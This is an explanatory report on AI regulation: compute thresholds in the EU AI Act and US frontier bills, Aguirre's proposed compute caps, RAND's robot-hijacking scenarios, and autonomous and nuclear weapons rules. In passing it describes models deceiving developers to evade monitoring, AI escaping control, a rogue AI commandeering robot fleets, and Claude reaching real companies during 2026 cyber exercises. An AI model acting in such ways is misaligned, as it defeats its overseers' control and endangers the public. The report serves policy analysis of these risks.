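The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats general-purpose models as a separate category and regulates the most capable of them more strictly.

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products, but it doesn't specify how much generality is significant. Under a rough test in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model qualifies if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A program that only plays chess or models the weather doesn't qualify, even if its training used ten times as much computation. Officials can apply this test in minutes, but it doesn't measure how well a model does unfamiliar tasks.

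At this step, developers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Free open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

The second step concerns "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm to the European market, public health, safety, security, basic rights or society. A general-purpose model reaches this step if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its total training computation passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception.

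The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. The criteria in the Act's Annex XIII include the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the training data, benchmark results, autonomy, the ability to learn new tasks, the tools a model can use and the number of users. Tools and users have little to do with intelligence, so the Commission can give some weight to what a model is connected to.

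The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by simulated attack, and assess and reduce its risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and sabotage. The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, from August 2026 the Commission could fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

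One weakness of covering "the most advanced models" is that the standard rises as models improve. An ability that was at the frontier in 2024 is ordinary now but no less dangerous. The fixed compute threshold partly corrects for this, since a model that exceeds it remains covered when better ones appear.

### Estimating a model's training computation

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate which lines it crosses. The usual rule is

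$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the training computation in FLOP, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. To predict one token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens,

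$$C \approx 6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 3.6 \times 10^{25}$$

This model's training compute is more than three times the European threshold but about a third of the 10²⁶ threshold in American laws. A company releasing the model in both the EU and California would have to notify the European Commission, but California's frontier law would not apply to the model.

The estimate depends on design choices that users never see. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token. If this model used 40 billion per token, its training would take about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both thresholds.

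Training after the main run can instead raise a model's compute total. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. For a model with $N$ parameters, each practice token takes roughly $2N$ operations to generate and $6N$ to learn from. With 400 billion parameters, 20 trillion such tokens would add 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to bring the original model up to 10²⁶. Whether the model reaches that figure can therefore depend on whether a law counts this later training.

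### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. This definition is close to the EU's test for a general-purpose model, but California places no duties on developers whose general-purpose models fall below the compute threshold.

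All frontier developers must publish certain information when they release a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in 2026 to follow California's approach, takes effect in January 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that New York and California use revenue only to identify large developers, so a company with no sales can still be a frontier developer, with lighter duties. Illinois has since enacted its own law, SB 315. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident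 reporting. None of them requires a licence to release a model.

Under California's definition, losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. The state laws may therefore not require a report when an AI has escaped control but hasn't yet hurt anyone, which is when a warning would be most useful. They do cover a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The Future of Privacy Forum found that a federal draft from June 2026 dropped both the requirement of actual harm and the provision on deception.

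### Three federal bills

That draft was the Great American AI Act, a broad package that would have turned the state frontier laws into federal ones. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that its wording could override the state laws. Part of the package became the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July with four other members.

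The July bill uses California's definition of a foundation model and the same 10²⁶ threshold, then classifies developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit. A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. Licensed outside organisations must also assess whether it controls catastrophic risk well enough.

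Each tier requires both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that had spent $20 billion of investors' money without selling anything would fall into neither, even if it had the most capable model in the world. A revenue requirement is a sensible way to exempt small firms, but in this case the spending requirement would exempt them by itself.

The bill also contains something close to a risk threshold. It considers risk controls adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. It sets no upper limit on that risk, so a model with very large expected benefits could lawfully carry a risk that regulators of aircraft or nuclear plants would not accept. The bill excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government, which would leave out much military use.

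By December, Trahan had a revised version, and there were two stronger proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent organisations to check models. The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

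SAFE would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing centre, a power that no earlier bill included. The centre could make companies set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or limit the inputs used to develop new models. It could also require human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Limiting capability growth requires an agreed way to measure general ability, and the tests go out of date within months. Limits on inputs such as chips would be easier to enforce.

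SAFE's emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of task that AI agents can complete kept doubling every 131 days, the rate METR estimated in January, it would grow about 18-fold in that time.

| Law or bill | What triggers it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Significant generality; roughly, over 10²³ FLOP and able to generate language, images or video | In force |
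| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP; the Commission can also designate models | In force |
| California SB 53 | Foundation model above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Follows California's approach | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | July text: foundation model above 10²⁶ operations; more duties for larger developers | Introduced in July; since revised |
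| MONITOR Act | Advanced AI models | Introduced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier AI models | Discussion draft |

SAFE is the only one of the three late-2026 proposals with formal support from both parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) names one Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah, and two Democrats.

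An earlier Senate bill defined an advanced AI system only by training computation above 10²⁶ operations, with no requirement of general capability, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A weather model above that threshold would have faced the same federal tests for scheming and loss of control as a chatbot.

### Why compute is convenient and increasingly unreliable

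Compute has advantages as a trigger. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. Outsiders can check the figure against the developer's chips and electricity bills. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold excludes universities and small firms without a separate exemption.

It works as a stand-in for ability because, with similar methods and data, models trained with more computation have reliably performed better. The methods don't stay similar, however. If better methods halve the computation that a given ability requires every $h$ years, the requirement after $t$ years is

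$$C(t) = C_0 \times 2^{-t/h}$$

Suppose, as an illustration, that a dangerous ability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today and that the requirement halves every year. In a little over three years, developers could produce the same ability with 10²⁵ FLOP, and a law with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would not cover it.

Developers can also use distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of a stronger one and gains some of its ability without repeating the expensive training run. The FRONTIER Act's July definition counts the computation used to train a model and later modify it, but has no provision for the computation used to train the separate model it learned from. A threshold based on training computation also doesn't count the computation people use when they run a model for longer, or the tools they add to it.

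In specialised fields the gap can be very wide. With the thousandfold gain from specialised data that Goemans and colleagues mentioned, a biology model trained with 10²³ FLOP could match, in its own field, a model trained with 10²⁶. It might also be too narrow to count as a foundation model, in which case both its training compute and its narrowness would put it outside the American laws.

Falling chip prices cause the opposite error, because more companies can afford to cross a fixed line with models that are no longer remarkable. The FRONTIER Act's July text addresses only this second problem. Officials would review the line at least every two years and consider gains in efficiency, but they could only raise it, even if they found that models trained with 10²⁵ operations had become dangerous. The EU's version seems better designed, because the Commission can amend its threshold in either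 direction and designate individual models below it.

The FRONTIER Act covers some changes made after training. Releasing a model's parameters to the public, or adding a feature that calls for a new risk assessment, counts as a substantial modification. But the rule applies only to changes the developer makes, so it would not cover an outsider connecting the model to a laboratory.

### What 166 experts thought about thresholds

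AI policy experts were already divided over compute in 2024. That autumn, Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 people to take part in a survey, which they reported in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), a white paper hosted by an Oxford research group. Most of the invitees belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, and the rest were AI researchers from elsewhere. Of the 166 who took part, 116 finished. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and could skip any.

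| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should be future-proof | 1.47 |
| Compute thresholds alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Compute thresholds should identify systems for further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should be based on training compute | 0.28 |
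| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Respondents disagreed more about whether some thresholds should use training compute than about any other statement. On using compute to identify systems for closer examination, people in the private sector averaged −0.17 and everyone else averaged 0.79. People in the private sector might know more about how poorly compute predicts risk, or they might not want regulators to examine their companies' models. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and only about a fifth of respondents who gave a sector worked in private companies.

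Two of the qualities that respondents wanted most conflict here. Compute is about the easiest quantity for an outsider to verify, but compute thresholds go out of date quickly. Tests of dangerous abilities measure the danger more directly, but respondents agreed strongly (1.21) that the limits of present tests make capability thresholds hard to set and check. That may be why they favoured using several kinds of threshold for different purposes.

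A public consultation that Schuett and colleagues ran alongside the survey drew 45 participants. Twenty-five called training compute an imperfect measure of risk, and 14 worried that a numerical threshold would become outdated. Twenty-six said compute thresholds should complement other types of threshold, while three thought compute thresholds were enough alone. Participants also suggested considering an AI's autonomy, the number of people it reaches and the setting in which people use it.

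These results are better evidence about which type of threshold to use than about whether to use thresholds at all. The survey had no question on whether thresholds were a good idea, and people who think they aren't may have been less inclined to respond to 98 statements about them. The survey also took place just as companies began to sell models that reason at length before answering. Those models get much of their ability from computation during use, so experts might well trust a threshold based on training computation less today.

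### Aguirre's proposal to close the gates

All these laws allow companies to build more capable models if they meet certain duties. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, wants governments to prevent some models from being built. He goes further than Virk, who treated a gate as something to watch.

In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Aguirre (2023) argued that AI was already close to surpassing people. GPT-4 matched typical people on a wide range of intellectual tasks, and its training had taken an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. He suggested that about 10²⁵ FLOP might mark the boundary between AI that competes with people and AI that surpasses them. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown 100-million-fold in ten years, and he saw no reason for that growth to stop at the boundary by itself.

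He argues for stopping there because he thinks humanity will otherwise probably lose control. Companies are competing to build more capable general models, and each generation helps to build the next by writing code, designing chips and training other models. Success brings in more money and talent, and almost nothing slows the process down, so he concludes that it will continue until AI matches human experts. AI well beyond them would then be a short step away, since many expert-level copies could work in parallel at high speed and share what they learn. He thinks human institutions almost certainly couldn't control such systems.

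The feedback he described has grown stronger since. His last step is the most disputed, because it assumes that control won't improve along with ability. But his recommendation didn't require certainty, because he thought people could get nearly all the benefits they want from AI inside the gate and build the rest later, while a mistake outside it would probably be permanent.

He proposed a hard limit on the computation used to train any one neural network, and another on how fast it runs. He estimated that a GPT-4-like model needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second to match the speed of human thought. A speed limit would stop a company from running a permitted model so fast that nobody could follow what it was doing.

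### From a compute limit to three properties

The 2025 version of the essay, *Keep the Future Human*, defines the danger more precisely. Aguirre reinterprets AGI as "autonomous general intelligence", meaning AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. For example, AlphaFold is expert at its task but narrow and passive, and GPT-4 was general but not very autonomous or expert. Aguirre thinks AI with one or two of these properties can be a powerful tool that people still control, while AI with all three could replace people.

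An appendix turns this into tiers.

| Tier | AI system | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | No special rules |
| 1 | Strong in one | A safety case for some uses |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration, a safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Government approval before development, then a safety case guaranteeing that risk is low and people keep control |
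| 4 | Above 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap |

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough. In Tier 3, the developer would also need an off switch that nobody can remove, which directly addresses Virk's Gate 3.

The essay argues against building anything in the triple overlap, but the outright ban in the tiers is based on compute. A system with all three properties could be legal below the compute caps if its developer could guarantee its safety. Nobody knows how to do that for a highly capable autonomous AI, so for now the effect might be the same as banning these systems.

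The training cap is 100 times the boundary Aguirre suggested in 2023. GPT-6 Astra would probably belong in at least Tier 3 because it has broad abilities and is skilled at hacking unaided. Governments adopting the plan now would have to restrict products that already exceed its limits and that companies have sold to the public.

### Enforcing a cap

Aguirre would start with advanced AI chips. A few companies design and make nearly all of them, so governments could intervene at a small number of companies. Developers would report large training runs. New chips would contain hardware that confirms their location, and they would need a renewable digital permit to keep working. Countries would check one another's compliance under an agreement that the United States and China would have to lead.

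Some arithmetic supports the idea that a very large run is hard to hide. Suppose a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second and training uses 40% of that. With 100,000 chips, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP takes

$$\frac{10^{27}}{10^5 \times 0.4 \times 10^{15}} = 2.5 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds}$$

or about 290 days. A building with that many chips uses as much electricity as a city, and satellites can see it. But a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take the same building less than three days, or 1,000 chips about 290 days. If better methods pushed dangerous abilities down to that level, inspectors would have to look for much smaller sites, including ones full of older chips without the new controls.

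Aguirre also proposes making developers of systems with all three properties strictly liable for the harm they cause, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Executives could be held personally responsible. Systems that clearly lack one of the properties would face milder rules. This gives companies a reason to build narrower or less autonomous AI even before regulators inspect their systems. Liability works poorly for the worst outcomes, since no company could pay for a global catastrophe and there might be no functioning court to order payment.

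### Objections to closing the gates

The most common objection is that a country that stops will fall behind one that doesn't. Aguirre answers that nobody wins a race to build something that nobody can control, so stopping is in each country's own interest. This persuades only governments that agree nobody can control the technology. A government that thought it could do so would have a strong reason to cheat, so the proposal depends heavily on inspection.

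Critics also object that these limits would delay some benefits and prevent others. In 2023, Aguirre could cite narrow systems that had transformed particular fields, and AlphaFold is still a good example. But general-purpose models have since produced new mathematics that narrow ones had not, so the claim that people could have "nearly all of the benefits" under such limits now looks too optimistic. Delay would also harm patients if a prohibited AI would have found a treatment years earlier. How much weight these losses deserve depends on the size of the risk, and people's estimates of that differ by a factor of ten or more.

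The three-property scheme has its own problem, because autonomy is easy to add. Aguirre noted in 2023 that programmers were learning to make models work better by building software "scaffolding" around them. A general, expert model that only answers questions belongs in Tier 2, but a short program that feeds its answers back as new instructions can turn it into an agent. To account for this, the appendix counts a system as autonomous if people could easily make it so. Applied strictly, this rule puts nearly every general model with expert ability in Tier 3 and leaves little in the middle tier, which was supposed to hold the safe, useful tools.

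## Rules based on robots, weapons and physical access

A limit on training computation applies to a model wherever it runs. Other rules depend on what an AI is connected to, such as a car, a factory robot, a weapon or a nuclear command system. These rules have the practical advantage that an inspector can measure how hard a robot arm pushes, or find out whether a drone carries explosives, without knowing how intelligent the software is.

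### Robots that an attacker could take over

In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, four RAND researchers consider what would happen if Virk's first two gates opened in the same machine (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, September 2025). They worry mainly about robots that Americans will have bought for ordinary work, and leave out robots that a hostile army builds and sends into battle.

Anyone who takes over a robot's computer also controls its limbs, but a hijacker gains little from a machine that can only vacuum floors. The researchers are most concerned about robots that combine high mobility, hands that can manipulate objects skilfully, and enough onboard computing power to run AGI, by which they mean AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Millions of such robots might be "one software update or hack away" from working for an attacker. A robot that runs harmless narrow software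 is therefore still a concern if its hardware could later run a much more capable model.

In the most detailed scenario, an attacker takes over machines around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to hundreds of oil and gas tanks, while other vehicles block the highways and railways. The attack endangers about a million people and disrupts a third of the country's container shipping capacity. Repairs could be slow if robots had already replaced the people who knew how to do them.

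Most of the machines in this scenario are specialised vehicles. The cars, drones and locomotives don't need hands or an onboard AGI, although a robot with hands could help load the explosives. The scenario is better evidence for securing every large robot than for singling out the most general ones. The argument for singling out the most general robots is that a hijacker could use them for more kinds of attack, in more places.

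### The pyramid and the example policies

Vermeer and colleagues arrange the defences in a three-layer pyramid. The bottom layer is safe design. For example, a robot that malfunctions should lose its abilities gradually and go somewhere harmless, such as the side of the road. The middle layer is security against tampering and hacking. The top layer is law, which ranges from liability for manufacturers to bans and must also deal with manufacturers who ignore the lower layers.

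One proposal applies least functionality, a design principle from cybersecurity, to robots. A robot would have only the sensors, limbs, strength and processing power that its job requires, and regulators would ask for a justification of anything more. This is easy to apply to a vacuum cleaner but much harder to apply to a humanoid, since people want humanoids for jobs that nobody has specified in advance.

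Their example policies include these:

- Keep AGI out of the controllers of mobile robots, cars and drones, and use narrow AI there. An AGI could still help to create the narrow controller.
- Forbid AGI to build or download robot controllers unless a person authorises and supervises it.
- Block wireless signals from unauthorised sources, and update a robot's software only while it is at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station.
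- Limit speed, range of motion and force. A robot that lifts elderly people might have a weak grip so that it can't pinch them.
- Require receivers for signals that keep robots away from places such as oil refineries, and for commands to shut down safely.

The ban on AGI in controllers would be hard to apply because people disagree about what AGI is. GPT-6 Astra has already used camera images to determine where a robot's gripper should go, and whether the ban covered that would depend on the law's definition of AGI. A limit on force would avoid this problem, but it would have to be built into the motors so that an attacker who controls the software couldn't remove it.

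Some of the policies also conflict. A robot that accepts no outside signals is hard to hijack but hard to stop, so Vermeer and colleagues make an exception for an encrypted link to an authorised person. An attacker could try to imitate that person, or broadcast false keep-away and shutdown signals. The researchers want a malfunctioning robot to avoid people first, then critical infrastructure, and only then look for a place to wait for repair.

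The emphasis on onboard computing also leaves a gap, because a robot with a cheap processor can take instructions from a large model in a data centre. The wireless restrictions would block this only for unauthorised data centres, and a company selling such robots would want to authorise its own.

### A vacuum cleaner and a humanoid

Vermeer and colleagues would base restrictions on both what a robot can do and where it is. For example, they would usually allow a robot vacuum at home with minimal regulation, because it moves slowly, has no hands and can't run a large model. They might add some rules if it worked near vulnerable people or on a military base.

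They would ban the same vacuum from a military command centre. It is no more capable there than in a family's living room, and the benefit is still only a clean floor. But someone could use its camera to spy on military plans instead of on the family.

A humanoid with onboard AGI has all three of the properties that worry them, but they don't propose banning it everywhere. They suggest careful regulation, with bans in some sensitive settings, and they would ban the production and sale of an armed version for any civilian use. But if lawmakers also adopted the example ban on AGI in controllers, a humanoid that an AGI controlled directly would be illegal even in a home. How strict the framework is therefore depends heavily on which of its examples a government adopts.

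### RAND's doubts about its own proposals

The strength and dexterity that make a robot dangerous also make it useful, so Vermeer and colleagues see few restrictions, if any, that would reduce the risk in every setting without an economic cost. They also worry that American rules that applied only to American makers could increase the share of robots that come from China, where many of the leading humanoid makers are based. They consider a larger Chinese share a security risk in itself. The researchers suggest that foreign companies might have to meet the same standards before selling in the United States.

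They also doubt that the rules could be enforced. Criminals may build robots that violate them, and there could be too many robots to inspect. Legitimate companies might follow the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose, for example by selling a humanoid robot with a small processor and a socket for a larger one.

Vermeer and colleagues still want governments to start now, while designs and standards are easy to change, and to set up dedicated institutions like those that oversee aviation. The timing argument is convincing for hardware. Makers shipped only about 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, and requiring a secure update system in the next million is easier than recalling them later.

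### The levels of driving automation

Cars already have a scale that combines ability and setting. SAE International, an engineering organisation, first published its levels of driving automation in 2014.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or intervenes briefly, as in emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
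| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road constantly |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Takes over when the car asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions, and reaches safety unaided if it can't continue | Nothing while those conditions last |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

A car moves up a level when its maker gives it more of the responsibility for driving. The step from Level 2 to Level 3 is especially important because the driver is then allowed to stop watching the road. Better performance alone doesn't raise the level, so a Level 2 car that never made a mistake would stay at Level 2 as long as its driver had to supervise it.

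The levels of driving automation have no legal force of their own, but lawmakers use them. California, for example, requires permits for testing or deploying cars at Level 3 and above on public roads. The levels don't measure how well a car drives, so regulators need other evidence for that, such as crash reports. Waymo's taxis remained Level 4 even when they repeatedly mishandled construction zones on freeways.

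### Machinery and safety components in the EU

The European Union has stricter rules for AI that people's safety depends on. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes an AI system as "high-risk" if EU law requires an outside body to check a product, such as a machine, before sale, and the AI is either that product or a safety component of it. A safety component is a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people or property. The developer of a high-risk system must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and make the system accurate and secure. These duties are separate from the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

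The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an outside check for machine-learning systems that have "self-evolving behaviour" and ensure safety functions. For example, a factory robot might use a system that keeps learning to recognise people so that it can stop when a worker comes close. That system would need the check because a failure could injure the worker. The same system wouldn't need the check if the robot used it only to sort parcels inside a locked cage. It is less clear how the rule treats a network that did all its learning before the sale and no longer changes.

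The AI Act also classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Few other rules cover AI that controls infrastructure without a robot. The Act's high-risk rules for AI in products were originally due to start in August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028 at the latest.

A robot maker may be able to avoid the outside check for its most capable AI. It could let a general-purpose model control a household robot's arms and add a simple device that cuts power to the motors when the force gets too high. If only the device performs the safety function, the outside check may not have to cover the model's decisions. The device would stop the robot from crushing someone's hand, but not from leaving a pan on a lit stove, which takes no unusual force.

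### American rules for autonomous weapons

American rules for weapons depend mainly on who chooses the target. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires special approval for most autonomous weapons, meaning those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. A weapon with an autonomous mode needs this approval even if it also has a less autonomous one.

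The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which attack targets that an operator has selected. It also exempts some defensive systems that operators supervise, such as guns that protect a crewed ship against a sudden missile attack. These systems may select their own targets, but only objects, not people. The directive does not apply at all to cyber capabilities or unarmed platforms.

Outsiders know little about how the review has worked. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 report that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review in the directive's original 2012 version. In January 2023, an official declined to tell campaigners whether any had. Perhaps no weapon needed the review, or perhaps the results were secret.

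AI makes the review harder because it changes quickly. The directive requires a new review if changes to a weapon's algorithms, missions or targets take it outside what officials approved. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, point out that armies have good reason to retrain a model on new battlefield data, and that testing one version can take longer than developing the next. Even a small change to the training data can alter a model's behaviour. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that much of the review can happen during development. This would save time, but it doesn't settle how much retraining turns an approved weapon into a new one.

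In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. On 23 September, after the deadline, Wood and Hamilton still described the two-stage review in the present tense. According to *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026), the memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts with any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI, apart from limited waivers. That makes it harder for a developer to set its own limits on military use.

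Congress may make parts of the directive permanent. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft of the annual defence bill, completed by a Senate committee on 10 June, that would write the review into law. The draft would also require ways for operators to intervene and take manual control, and a record of failures and near misses. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI.

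### Weapons and the software that commands them

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, argues that officials wrongly apply the directive to the drone or missile, when the decision to strike may come from software that combines sensor data, picks targets and assigns drones to them. Ukraine's Delta system already coordinates many of the roughly 400 types of drone the country uses, though people still decide whether to attack.

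The directive's definition already fits such software, because it depends on selecting and engaging targets and doesn't mention wings or explosives. CSIS accepts this and wants the wording to name software explicitly, which seems sensible. But CSIS would also include any military AI agent whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction". Software that schedules fuel deliveries might meet that test, and senior officials can't review every update to it.

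Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends a more modest revision. According to the article, people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", though the directive treats them differently. The confusion matters because a weapon's label determines whether it needs senior approval.

### United Nations talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under a treaty on conventional weapons, but no treaty specifically limits them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums haven't agreed on a definition either. Many governments favour banning autonomous weapons that armies can't use lawfully and regulating the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently predict and those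 that target people. Under its proposal, a system that could legally shoot down missiles would become illegal if an army set it to attack soldiers.

The Geneva group had until 2026 to set out the elements of an agreement. It decides by consensus, so one government can block a result. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin) reports that the discussions expanded to New York in 2025. In June 2026, UN members also held an "informal exchange", their first UN meeting on military AI more generally (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*).

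### Human control of nuclear weapons

Nuclear rules don't depend on how capable an AI is. The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, adopted on 1 December 2025, calls for people to keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems that use AI. Resolutions of this kind are not legally binding.

According to the United Nations, 118 countries voted in favour, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. The opponents included six of the nine nuclear-armed countries: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Voting against didn't mean that they wanted machines to launch missiles, since the United States, Britain and France had promised in 2022 to keep people in control of nuclear decisions. The American and Chinese presidents agreed on the same principle in 2024.

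The United States seems to object mainly to international regulation. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation's complaint that a companion resolution could lead to "a global governance regime", and presents the nuclear vote as reflecting the same outlook.

The Senate committee's draft would forbid AI to make any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. An AI could still give a false warning of an attack, as the Soviet satellite system did in 1983, and leave an officer a few minutes to decide whether to believe it. The draft also omits a proposed ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons. The UN resolution is broader because it covers the whole command system, but the countries with most of the nuclear weapons voted against it.

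### Robots that share a model

A fleet can be dangerous even if every robot in it passes a safety test, because robots that run the same model tend to make the same mistake in the same situation. Suppose each robot in a fleet of 10,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a dangerous error on a given day, which averages one error a day across the fleet. If the errors are independent, five or more will happen on only about one day in 270, and emergency services can plan for that.

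If every error had a shared cause, such as a faulty update, the fleet would work perfectly on 9,999 days out of 10,000, and all 10,000 robots would fail together on the remaining day. The average would still be one error a day, but no emergency service could cope with 10,000 failures at once.

Real fleets would fall somewhere in between. Reliability engineers often estimate the share of failures that have a common cause, and call it $\beta$. If each robot's daily chance of failure is $p$, the chance that the whole fleet fails on a given day is

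$$P(\text{fleet fails}) = \beta p$$

If $\beta$ is 1% in this example, the whole fleet fails about once in 2,700 years. Expanding the fleet to a million robots wouldn't make that failure more frequent, but 100 times as many robots would fail at once. Tests on single robots can be used to estimate $p$, but they reveal little about $\beta$.

Waymo had a milder failure of this kind in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, when many of its cars needed human help at once. An attacker could also cause a shared failure deliberately. Vermeer and colleagues warn that a state or a rogue AI might exploit one flaw common to many robots to send them all malicious instructions.

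A shared model also lets a company correct every robot with one update, as Waymo tried to do when it recalled nearly 4,000 cars. Companies can limit the danger by updating a few hundred machines first, or by having separate software monitor the main model. A gradual update will reveal mistakes that occur in ordinary use but may miss one that occurs only in a rare emergency. The SAE levels and the EU's machinery rules don't become stricter as more machines share a model, although a threshold based on that number would be fairly easy to check.

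### Access through people and ordinary networks

These rules work best when an organisation deliberately gives an AI direct control of a machine. They cover less as the connection between the AI and the machine becomes less direct, as the examples below show.

| Example | Do the rules apply? |
|---|---|
| An American military drone selects and attacks targets unaided | Yes, it usually needs senior approval twice |
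| Military software suggests targets and an officer selects one | Other weapons rules apply, but it doesn't need the senior review |
| A military AI disables a power station by hacking it | Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber capabilities |
| A self-evolving system stops a European factory robot near workers | Yes, it needs an outside check from January 2027 |
| A chatbot changes a building's heating through the manager's web page | Generally not |
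| A chatbot pays someone to collect chemicals and deliver them | No |

One reason to leave out an AI that acts through a person is that the law already holds people responsible for what they do. Another is that a rule covering every AI that gives practical advice would apply to nearly every chatbot. But personal responsibility gives little protection if each worker sees only a harmless part of the job. RAND's extinction study treated human helpers as a possible substitute for capable robots, so a government that regulated only the robots would not address an AI that used people instead.

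Most of these rules depend on what a system is for, so they can miss a system that reaches something over a network without anyone intending it to. Claude reached real companies this way during the cybersecurity exercises of 2026, and a rule about intended use would not have applied. Cybersecurity rules for power stations and water companies cover part of this gap.

Protecting the target itself is more reliable because it doesn't require knowing in advance which AI will attack or how. RAND's keep-out zones around refineries do this in part, but they work only on robots that carry the right receiver. Physical interlocks on the refinery's own equipment don't depend on a receiver.
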